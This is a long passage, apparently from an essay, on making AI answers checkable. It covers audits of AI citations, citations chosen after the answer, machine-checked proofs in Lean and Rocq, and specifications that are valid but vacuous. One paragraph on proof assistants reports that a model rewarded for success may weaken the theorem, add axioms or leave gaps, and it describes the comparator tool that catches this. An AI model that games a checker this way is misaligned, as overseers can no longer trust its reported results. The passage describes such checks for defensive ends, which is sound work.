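### From links to symbolic references

A citation is easier to check when it links to the relevant passage, because the reader doesn't have to search the whole document. Husain, in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, describes a tool that turned a patient's chart into an expert report for workers' compensation cases, often fifty pages or longer. Confirming the report could take the doctor as long as writing it. Husain advised the tool's founder to have it extract individual facts instead, link each one to its source page, and point out where two examinations conflict. The tool would then assemble the report from facts the doctor had already checked.

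Even with the right passage open, a reader has to compare a paraphrase with the original, whereas a program can check an exact quotation character by character. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, an early system that quoted its sources. It marked quotations with a special syntax so that a program could confirm they were verbatim, and human raters judged whether they supported the answer. The developers trained a second model to predict those ratings, and used it to choose between candidate answers, to train GopherCite further and to decide when it should decline to answer. Constrained decoding could also prevent misquotation by allowing only tokens that continue a passage in the source.

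*Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes that an AI system should, by default, answer with a quotation from a primary source, name the quotation's author, label its own inferences and admit when it found no source. One commenter objected that this works only when someone has already written the fact down at a level that suits the reader. The author agreed that people mostly want explanation and synthesis from language models. Copyright may be another obstacle. A commenter reported that Anthropic's instructions to Claude on its website ruled out quotations longer than 15 words.

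For data in tables, the model need not write the values at all. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write the names of table cells in place of their contents, a method they called SymGen. Suppose a table of basketball results lists Portland as the visiting team's city and 102 as its points. The model writes:

`The {{ visitor.city }} team scored {{ visitor.points }} points.`

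A program then fills in the values, and the reader sees:

The Portland team scored 102 points.

The model refers to a table cell instead of typing the value, so it can't mistype it, and a reader who hovers over "102" sees which cell it came from. The model can also refer to a calculation, such as the sum of two quarters' points. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 game summaries and judged over 99.5 per cent correct. A simple program that matched numbers in finished text to the table chose the right cell less than half the time, because different cells can hold the same number.

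Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to judge whether game summaries matched their tables. Each person saw two summaries with references and two without. The researchers had planted errors in some summaries by replacing a number with one that differed by at most two. People caught the errors equally often either way, but they took 20 per cent less time with references. They also found the task 14 per cent easier and felt five per cent more confident, although their accuracy didn't justify the extra confidence.

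SymGen needs structured data. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (MIT News, 2024) points out that a reader may not notice when the model picks the wrong cell. The words around the values are also as unreliable as any other generated text. For example, the reference for 102 in "Portland won with 102 points" could be correct even if Portland lost.

### What audits have found

Few systems that search the open web offer more than links. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check answers from four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported their sentence. The engines whose answers people found most useful tended to have the smallest share of supporting citations, but four engines are too few to establish a pattern.

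Human checking is slow, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Its results matched human judgements 85 per cent of the time for recall and 78 per cent for precision. The entailment model couldn't detect partial support, so about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant were relevant. Two open models tested in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) scored only around 60 per cent on both measures.

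More recent audits cover commercial products. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) include deep-research tools, which run many searches and write long reports. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examine the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results.

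| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 303 questions put to nine search and research tools, August 2025 | 31–79% of a tool's citations supported their statement |
| Rao and colleagues | 53,090 web addresses from ten models and research agents | 3–13% of a model's addresses had probably never existed |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Cited pages failed to support 11% of claims |
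| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Cited pages failed to support about 43% of statements |

The last two rows cover the same product, but their error rates differ by a factor of four. Xu and colleagues used trending searches and split the answers into small claims. Agnoli and colleagues used longer health questions and judged whole statements, which are more likely to include an unsupported detail. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and none of the cited pages gave that advice. A further 20.8 per cent of all statements were factual but had no citation. Part of the gap may come from the software that judged whether the sources supported the answers. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed, so the 43 per cent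 figure is an estimate corrected for its errors.

In the DeepTRACE audit, GPT-5 had both the highest citation accuracy, 79 per cent in deep-research mode, and the lowest, 31 per cent in ordinary web search. The set-up around a model evidently affects accuracy a great deal. However, GPT-5 was also the judge, and its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. These products change quickly, so the figures apply only to the versions tested, and none of the audits gives a general error rate for AI citations.

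### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Audits often combine three failures that need different remedies: the source does not exist, it exists but does not support the claim, or it supports the claim but the model found it only after settling on the answer.

Programs can catch most invented web addresses. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. An archived copy means the link has gone dead. If there is none, the model probably made the address up, although the archive is incomplete. When models could use this tool to correct their own answers, the share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. Paywalls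 and blocks on automated visitors left 10 to 20 per cent of addresses unclassified. References to academic papers need a fuller check. For *CiteAudit* (2026), annotators compared the title, authors, venue and year of each reference with scholarly records.

A claim with an invented source can still be true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tested AI-written investment research, found a report that correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. Another report said that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's page it cited gives the date as 3 November. A link checker would pass this citation because the page exists, so finding the mistake requires a verifier that reads the page. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the claims in these reports could not be confirmed from their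 citations.

That verifier is often another language model, and it needs careful instructions. In *CompareDR* (2026), the checking model must count a source that covers one part of a claim as partial support, and must not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. It must also judge whether the original citation supports the claim separately from whether the claim is true, so that it doesn't accept a bad citation because it later found better evidence.

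In some research tools, one model plans the work, several others search and take notes, and another writes the report. The report can misstate an accurate note, or cite the wrong source because each set of notes has its own numbering. Annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compared the report's sentences with these notes instead of the original web pages, which helps locate the step where a mistake occurred.

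### Citations added after the answer

A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite whichever document mentions Berlin. If that document says that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct, and the output is the same as if the model had used the document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

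Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered correctly and cited the article on Heath Ledger. They then added four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. Adding words in this way moved 9 to 15 per cent of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 per cent on a fourth set from the wider web. Without the added words, none moved. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The test shows that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came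 from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for memory more directly. They replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have remembered it. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims they could test. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89 per cent of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. The rates also depend on the false date chosen. For one model, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when it was off by more than a century. A model is arguably right to ignore a passage with such an implausible date, but it should not then cite that passage.

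Entailment models did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from the others. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer, so a check for support will pass. This is convincing for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their own result. In the experiment, the edited passages contradicted the remembered claims, so a competent check for support should have caught them. The result is at least as much evidence that the entailment models were weak as it is for their explanation.

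Post-rationalisation matters less when a reader is checking a single claim, because a supporting passage is good evidence however the model found it, just as the certificate for a greatest common divisor is valid whoever supplies it. It becomes a problem if readers take a list of citations as a sign that the model weighed the evidence. A model that settles on an answer and then searches for support can find a supporting page for many false claims, and nothing in that process leads it to cite the pages that disagree.

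### Wrong sources, absences and syntheses

Attribution does not protect against errors in the source. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health Overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relation between an answer's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading documents can lead research tools to false conclusions. It describes a defence in which a second model searches the web for independent confirmation of each document's central claim. This adds a check on the source itself, but it can fail if the confirming pages all copied the same mistake.

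Claims of absence are hard to source because there is no passage to cite. If a summary states that a patient's medical record mentions no drug allergies, the source is the entire record. The best available evidence is a list of the pages the system read and the terms it searched for. A program can confirm that the word "allergy" appears nowhere in 200 pages, but it would miss a possible allergy described as "came out in a rash after amoxicillin". On the open web, where no search covers everything, the system can claim only that a particular search found nothing. Absence is easier to check in a complete table, where a program can confirm that no rows match.

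A claim that combines many sources can be wrong even if every citation is right. Suppose a report says that most of ten trials found a drug effective. The report may link to all ten trials and describe each accurately, but two of the papers may cover the same patients, or the model may have missed five trials that found no effect. Checking the claim means reading all ten papers and looking for others. If a reader judges each paper correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 60 per cent. *DeepFact* (2026) found in a pilot study that one research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a difficult one can take hours to check because its support is scattered across technical sources. Even annotators with doctoral-level expertise were slower and made more errors when a report fell just outside their speciality.

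### Checking inference across sources

The main open problem is to make the step from several sources to one conclusion as easy to check as a quotation. A system could present the conclusion as a short chain of labelled inferences that starts from exact quotations. Programs could then check the quotations and the arithmetic, leaving the reader to judge, for example, whether two trials measured the same outcome. The hard part is detecting an unstated premise. *CompareDR* forbids its checking model from filling in missing premises, but the model must first detect that one is missing.

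Researchers could measure progress with a set of conclusions that each draw on about ten documents. Experts would read all the documents and establish which conclusions follow. The researchers would then introduce errors into some of the sound conclusions, by removing a necessary premise or counting one study twice. A design would succeed if readers using it caught as many of the flawed conclusions as experts who read everything, wrongly rejected no more of the sound ones, and needed perhaps a tenth of the time. The SymGen study measured both speed and error detection, but only for numbers copied from a single table, where readers saved a fifth of the time.

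## Answers that come with a machine-checked proof

A conclusion drawn from ten papers is hard to check partly because it may depend on a premise that nobody wrote down. In a formal proof, every premise and inference is explicit, so a program can check the whole argument. The proof is a full certificate because it establishes the statement no matter who wrote it. But someone has to express the claim in a formal language and spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

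### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known. The user supplies a statement and a proof. The proof may come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model, because the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects it, looks only at the proof itself. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

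```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first two lines are the claim that for every natural number *n* there is a number *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*, which means that doubling a natural number gives an even number. The third line is the proof. It uses *n* itself as the value of *k*, along with a fact from Lean's library, 2 × *n* = *n* + *n*, which `.symm` reverses.

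Lean treats statements as types, much as a programming language has types for numbers and text. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains this to programmers by comparing a theorem to a function. The hypotheses are its parameters, the conclusion is its return type, and the proof is its body. This function takes a number *n* and must return a number *k* together with evidence that *n* + *n* = 2 × *k*. The kernel works out the type of the evidence that the third line returns. This evidence is the library fact with its sides swapped, so its type is *n* + *n* = 2 × *n*. The statement requires exactly that type when *k* is *n*, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof had given *n* + 1 as *k*, the kernel would have rejected it, because the library fact is not evidence that *n* + *n* = 2 × (*n* + 1).

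People usually write longer proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction". Tactics are complicated programs that may have bugs, but they only build proofs like the third line above, which the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic can therefore make a proof fail but can't make a false theorem pass. The kernel is small enough for other programmers to write their own versions. The Lean project (2026) recommends this because when two kernels give different results, the difference exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone.

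Every proof starts from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same. Users can add axioms, or leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any gaps.

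### Solvers that find the proof themselves

Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, automate most of the proof. The programmer annotates the code with what it must do, the tool turns these annotations into logical conditions, and an automatic solver such as Z3 tries to prove them.

Suppose a loop adds up ten doses of at most 50 milligrams each, and the specification requires that the total never exceed 500. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a property that holds after every round. Here, the invariant is that the total is at most 50*i* after *i* doses. The tool then generates three conditions. The invariant must hold at the start, when the total and *i* are both zero. If it holds after *i* doses, it must hold after one more, which it does because adding at most 50 to at most 50*i* gives at most 50(*i* + 1). When *i* reaches ten, the invariant must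 imply the specification. The solver proves all three almost instantly.

The solver and the program that generates the conditions are both part of the trusted base, and both are much larger than a kernel. Failures are also harder to interpret. When a solver fails, the code may be wrong, an annotation may be missing, or the solver may have run out of time. According to the Lean project, proofs about whole programs with Z3 were brittle because small edits to the code could break them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013.

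Writing the annotations takes training in logic that most programmers lack. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes dafny-annotator, a tool that adds the annotations automatically using a language model and a search procedure.

### The write-check-repair loop

Writing formal proofs by hand is very slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Formalising the Feit-Thompson theorem, a result in algebra, took six years.

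A language model can write Lean proofs in a loop. It reads the statement and writes a proof, and Lean either accepts the proof or reports where it failed, what it has established so far and what remains to be shown. The model then edits the proof and resubmits it. De Moura (2025) likens proving theorems in Lean to an interactive game. In one case, Lean rejected a file written by Anthropic's model Claude with the error "Ambiguous term". Claude traced the error to the name Gamma and switched to an unambiguous name, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses Gamma for two different things.

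Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are among the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many times the model tries, but retrying is dangerous with a fallible verifier. If a reviewer wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, a model that submits 300 bad answers has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the reviewer's errors are independent.

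A model rewarded for success might still weaken the statement, add an axiom or leave a gap in the proof. A tool called comparator, released in June 2026, guards against this. The Lean project describes it as a sandboxed judge that exports a proof and rechecks it independently. It also confirms that the theorem matches a reference statement and uses no extra axioms. The company Axiom uses it to stop its proof-writing agent from earning rewards without proving the assigned statement.

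### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than two. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a community project to formalise a proof in Lean. Its current phase is funded until 2029 and aims only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. In August 2026, Claude produced a complete formal proof in 11 days.

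Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents, copies of Claude working in parallel, lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores theorem statements as a graph, with each statement linked to those its proof relies on. An agent could pick any unproved statement and prove it assuming the statements it relied on were true. People occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. The agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

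Some of the statements the agents wrote along the way were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that passed one such review and failed the next. The first reviewer argued that one case was fine, but the second calculated it and found a counterexample. Errors like this waste time but don't threaten the result, because the kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement.

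After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to check the proof as a whole. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes that the statements it relies on are true, so two theorems that each assume the other would both pass. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the next day built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular proofs. The build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond the three standard axioms or if the proof has a gap. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one that Claude proved.

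Comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that relies only on Mathlib, and reran the entire proof through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently in Rust, also accepted everything. The team had patched nanoda for speed, but published the patches and left its logical rules unchanged.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades before Claude formalised a version of it. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof, so confidence in the result depended entirely on Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean.

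*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version of the statement in Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statement is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary value there and the statement excludes that case.

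Before certifying the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities heard from dozens of people who had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, counted 175,187 files and nearly 1.5 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). The fastest independent checker, con-leche, checked all the declarations in three minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine.

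Two checkers initially failed to confirm the proofs they were given, which were failures of completeness rather than soundness. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because the proof used a kind of definition that it didn't support. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Rubinstein's checks also confirmed Sernau and colleagues' 76,000-line version, but it adds little for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. It is mainly useful to people who want to study the argument, though it should also be easier to recheck and maintain.

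### Compiled code in 123 libraries

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on vast numbers of partly random inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using small test programs that feed them arbitrary data. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 of these libraries.

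EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 test entry points and any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error means using memory that the program shouldn't touch, and an assertion is a check that programmers write into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

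The proofs are about the compiled instructions that a processor executes, so a compiler bug can't undermine them. They assume a formal model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had previously been too expensive for almost everyone. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the typical proof takes about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. For comparison, CompCert, a compiler that people verified by hand, has eight lines of proof per line of source code.

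Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find crashes, because a step that can't be proved may point to an input that causes one. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

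A library can satisfy the no-crash property and still return wrong answers. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, which is a stronger property. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, using Verus to verify it.

Few people run the versions of the libraries that the proofs cover. Anthropic acknowledges that most users have x86 or ARM processors and use the standard C library glibc, whereas the verified programs use a simpler one, musl. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces different instructions, which need a new proof.

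*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap and shows how much harder it is. The string comparison routine takes 14 instructions with musl on RISC-V, but 316 with glibc on the x86 processor that Leip's team chose. The team proved a security property of one x86 program, covering every run from launch to exit. The theorem assumes that exact processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins.

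### What a reader still has to inspect

A kernel can check even a proof that nobody could read, because it checks each step using only that step, the rules of the logic and the earlier results that the step cites. It doesn't need the overall plan of the proof, just as someone can check the additions in a ledger without understanding the business. The reader has to inspect the trusted base, which differs between the three results.

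| | Fermat | Riemann | 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | One line about whole numbers | One line, plus Mathlib's definition of the zeta function | One for each entry point, converted from its fuzz test |
| Logic | Lean's, with three standard axioms | Lean's, with three standard axioms | Rocq's, with any axioms the proofs add |
| Checker | Lean's kernel, backed up by nanoda | Lean's kernel, backed up by several others | Rocq's kernel |
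| Model of the outside world | None | None | RISC-V processor and Linux |

A reader of the Fermat proof doesn't have to inspect the thousands of definitions between the axioms and the final theorem. Even if Claude had defined an intermediate concept badly, the theorem would still be about whole numbers, and its proof would still be valid. But the intermediate theorems may not mean what their names suggest. Claude proved several famous results only in the special cases that the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

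The list of axioms a proof depends on matters too. Lean can run compiled code and accept the result as a step in a proof, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled code doesn't match its logical definition. If the requested piece starts at an extremely distant position, the function should return nothing according to its definition, but the compiled code returns the whole text. The two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Proofs that rely on compiled code need an additional axiom, so a reader who sees only Lean's three standard axioms listed can rule this trick out.

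For software, the reader also has to know how the proof relates to the program. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems prove it correct. If the translation is wrong, the proof is about a different program. Axiom includes both the translation and the specification in the trusted base that humans need to review. Verifying compiled code avoids translating the source code, but the proofs are much longer and depend on a model of the processor.

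The risk is greater when a language model writes the formal version of a program by itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software toolkits, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the proofs cover only the model's formal version. Proofs can also miss bugs when they cover only part of a system. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) examines a bug in a cryptographic system after a project to verify its core components in Lean, and explains that the proofs had covered only certain parts of the system.

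Inspecting a trusted base can take more human effort than producing the proofs. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote the proofs with little supervision, and the harder task was writing the definitions and statements that people had to trust. Placing each formal theorem beside its English original made the review much easier, but a valid proof may still be of the wrong statement.

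### Cost, maintenance and unwritten rules

A machine-checked proof makes an answer easy to check but expensive to produce. The formula C + (1 − *p*)W counts the time spent checking and redoing work but not the cost of producing the certificate, which can be most of the total. Individuals can already afford smaller projects. Anthropic researchers formalised a theorem about sums of three primes in three days with three personal subscriptions to Claude. To show progress on cost, developers would have to publish the full expense of verifying ordinary software, including failed attempts and the time people spend on specifications, and that total would have to fall below the cost of a careful expert review of the same code.

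Proofs also need maintenance. When the Fermat team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26 per cent of the proof files changed and 19 per cent needed individual repair. The agents contributed to this fragility by proving each theorem in isolation. As a result, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file, and one basic lemma appears more than 300 times. A clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. The problem is worse for compiled software, because a small edit to the source can shift instructions throughout the program. A good test would be to keep the proofs for a library valid through a year of ordinary releases. The work needed for each update should depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the library.

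The hardest properties to prove are those that nobody has formalised. "Does not crash" applies to almost any program, but most rules about what a program should do are specific to that program and exist only in its developers' heads. A prescribing system that never crashes may still let a nurse approve her own order. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find violations of such implicit rules, and the simplest methods worked best. But a proof needs the rule written down, which is harder than finding a violation. Researchers could take programs with known logic bugs, have a model write the missing rules without seeing the bugs, and count how many bugs those rules exclude. They would also have to count the rules that forbid intended behaviour, because a model could exclude every bug by forbidding everything.

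## When the proof is valid but the specification is wrong

A specification can also forbid too little, and the checker will then accept programs that don't do their job. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a small example in Dafny. The task is to return the maximum of a list of numbers. Written out, the faulty solution looks roughly like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
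  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the output must satisfy. The method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], but Dafny still verifies the method because `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result isn't negative. The proof is valid, but the definition of `MaxCorrect` is wrong, since its name suggests a much stronger condition.

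A correct postcondition must require that the result appear in the list and that no number in the list be larger. The method also needs a precondition (a condition on its inputs) that the list isn't empty. Without it, no program could meet the specification, since an empty list contains nothing to return.

### Moving the burden of checking

Critics of formal verification argue that proofs only move the burden of checking from the program to the specification. Their argument rests on the fact that a proof checker, by definition, compares a program only with its specification. Anyone who relies on the program must therefore know what the specification requires, rather than assume that "verified" means "correct". The specification doesn't need to cover everything. Anthropic's no-crash proofs, for example, are useful on their own.

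Critics add that specifications will make up more of the remaining work as proofs get easier to produce, and the evidence mostly supports this. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct specifications for 52.3 per cent of the tasks in a Lean benchmark but proved only 4.9 per cent of programs correct in one attempt. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), agents running on GPT-5.4 proved programs correct for 72 of the 78 usable tasks in CLEVER, a similar benchmark. The agents could revise their proofs many times, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Models can still fail at the proof on harder tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 originally wrote correct code for 92 per cent of a set of competition problems but finished the proof for only 14 per cent.

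The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a specification is as hard to check as the program. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but its formal proof takes 13 million lines. For software, whether the specification is easier to check depends on how often specifications are wrong and how easily people notice the errors.

### Vacuous verification

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single figure for "verified" programs does not distinguish between three properties: the verifier accepts the proof, the proof is bound to the specification, and the specification captures what the user wanted. A proof is bound if at least one postcondition refers to something defined in a separate specification file. Binding fails if that file defines `MaxCorrect` perfectly but the method never mentions it. The maximum example has the first two properties but not the third.

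They first reproduced another group's system, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated 1,640 solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them. Of the accepted solutions, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition, 3.4 per cent had one that referred to nothing in the specification file, and only 1.9 per cent had one bound to the specification. On two harder sets of problems, the last figure was 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

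Most of the programs were nevertheless right, since 92.6 per cent of the solutions passed HumanEval's tests. Dafny had also proved some things about them, such as that they always finish, but not what they compute.

The binding test is syntactic and checks only for a name, so it rejects a sensible postcondition written directly into the method and accepts a named predicate that is always true. The prompt probably also contributed to the low figure. Its worked example, copied from the original system, had no postcondition and put the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but didn't test it separately. They blame the way people summarise such systems, not the system itself.

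Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any component whose proof isn't bound to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48 per cent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests, so the failure rates are only a rough measure of how often specifications are wrong.

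Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed, only 535 also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which test the precondition and postcondition as well as the code. Most of the working programs therefore came with a specification that did not pass. Someone who later changed such a program and relied on the proof to catch mistakes would have less protection than the word "verified" suggests. All these results come from one model.

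### Errors in expert-written specifications

People also write wrong specifications. Each of CLEVER's 161 tasks includes a human-written reference specification in Lean. Sosso and colleagues asked three sets of agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5, to write their own specifications from the task descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to explain why. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the tasks, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

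In 48 of the 80, the error came from expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 tasks, was to write "P and Q" for "if P, then Q". Suppose the requirement is that if a list isn't empty, the result is its largest number. The faulty version requires that the list isn't empty and that the result is its largest number. An empty list makes this false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. In another 12 tasks, missing or misplaced brackets made Lean group the conditions wrongly. Most of the other 32 errors came from misreading the task description.

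Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. If a specification is impossible to meet, the proof fails and someone investigates, but if it is too weak, the proof succeeds. Claude proved programs correct in 34 tasks where the audit had found the specification faulty. Another group's automated tests had earlier flagged only 18 of CLEVER's tasks as defective.

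Claude wrote specifications that it judged to be valid readings of 159 of the 161 descriptions, and Sosso and colleagues inspected its judgements and found them sound. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), by contrast, reports that only about a quarter of attempts captured the requirement when models had to write specifications for incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the verification tool could read than the other models did, but its final score was only slightly higher. The faulty code may have misled the models, whereas CLEVER's agents worked from a description alone. Anyone who has a model derive a specification from existing code therefore risks recording the bugs as intended behaviour.

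### Running a specification against examples

*VERINA* measures the soundness and completeness of a specification by the programs it accepts. If φ is the set of programs that meet the reference specification and φ̂ is the set that meet the model's, the model's specification is sound when it accepts only correct programs (φ̂ ⊆ φ) and complete when it accepts all of them (φ ⊆ φ̂).

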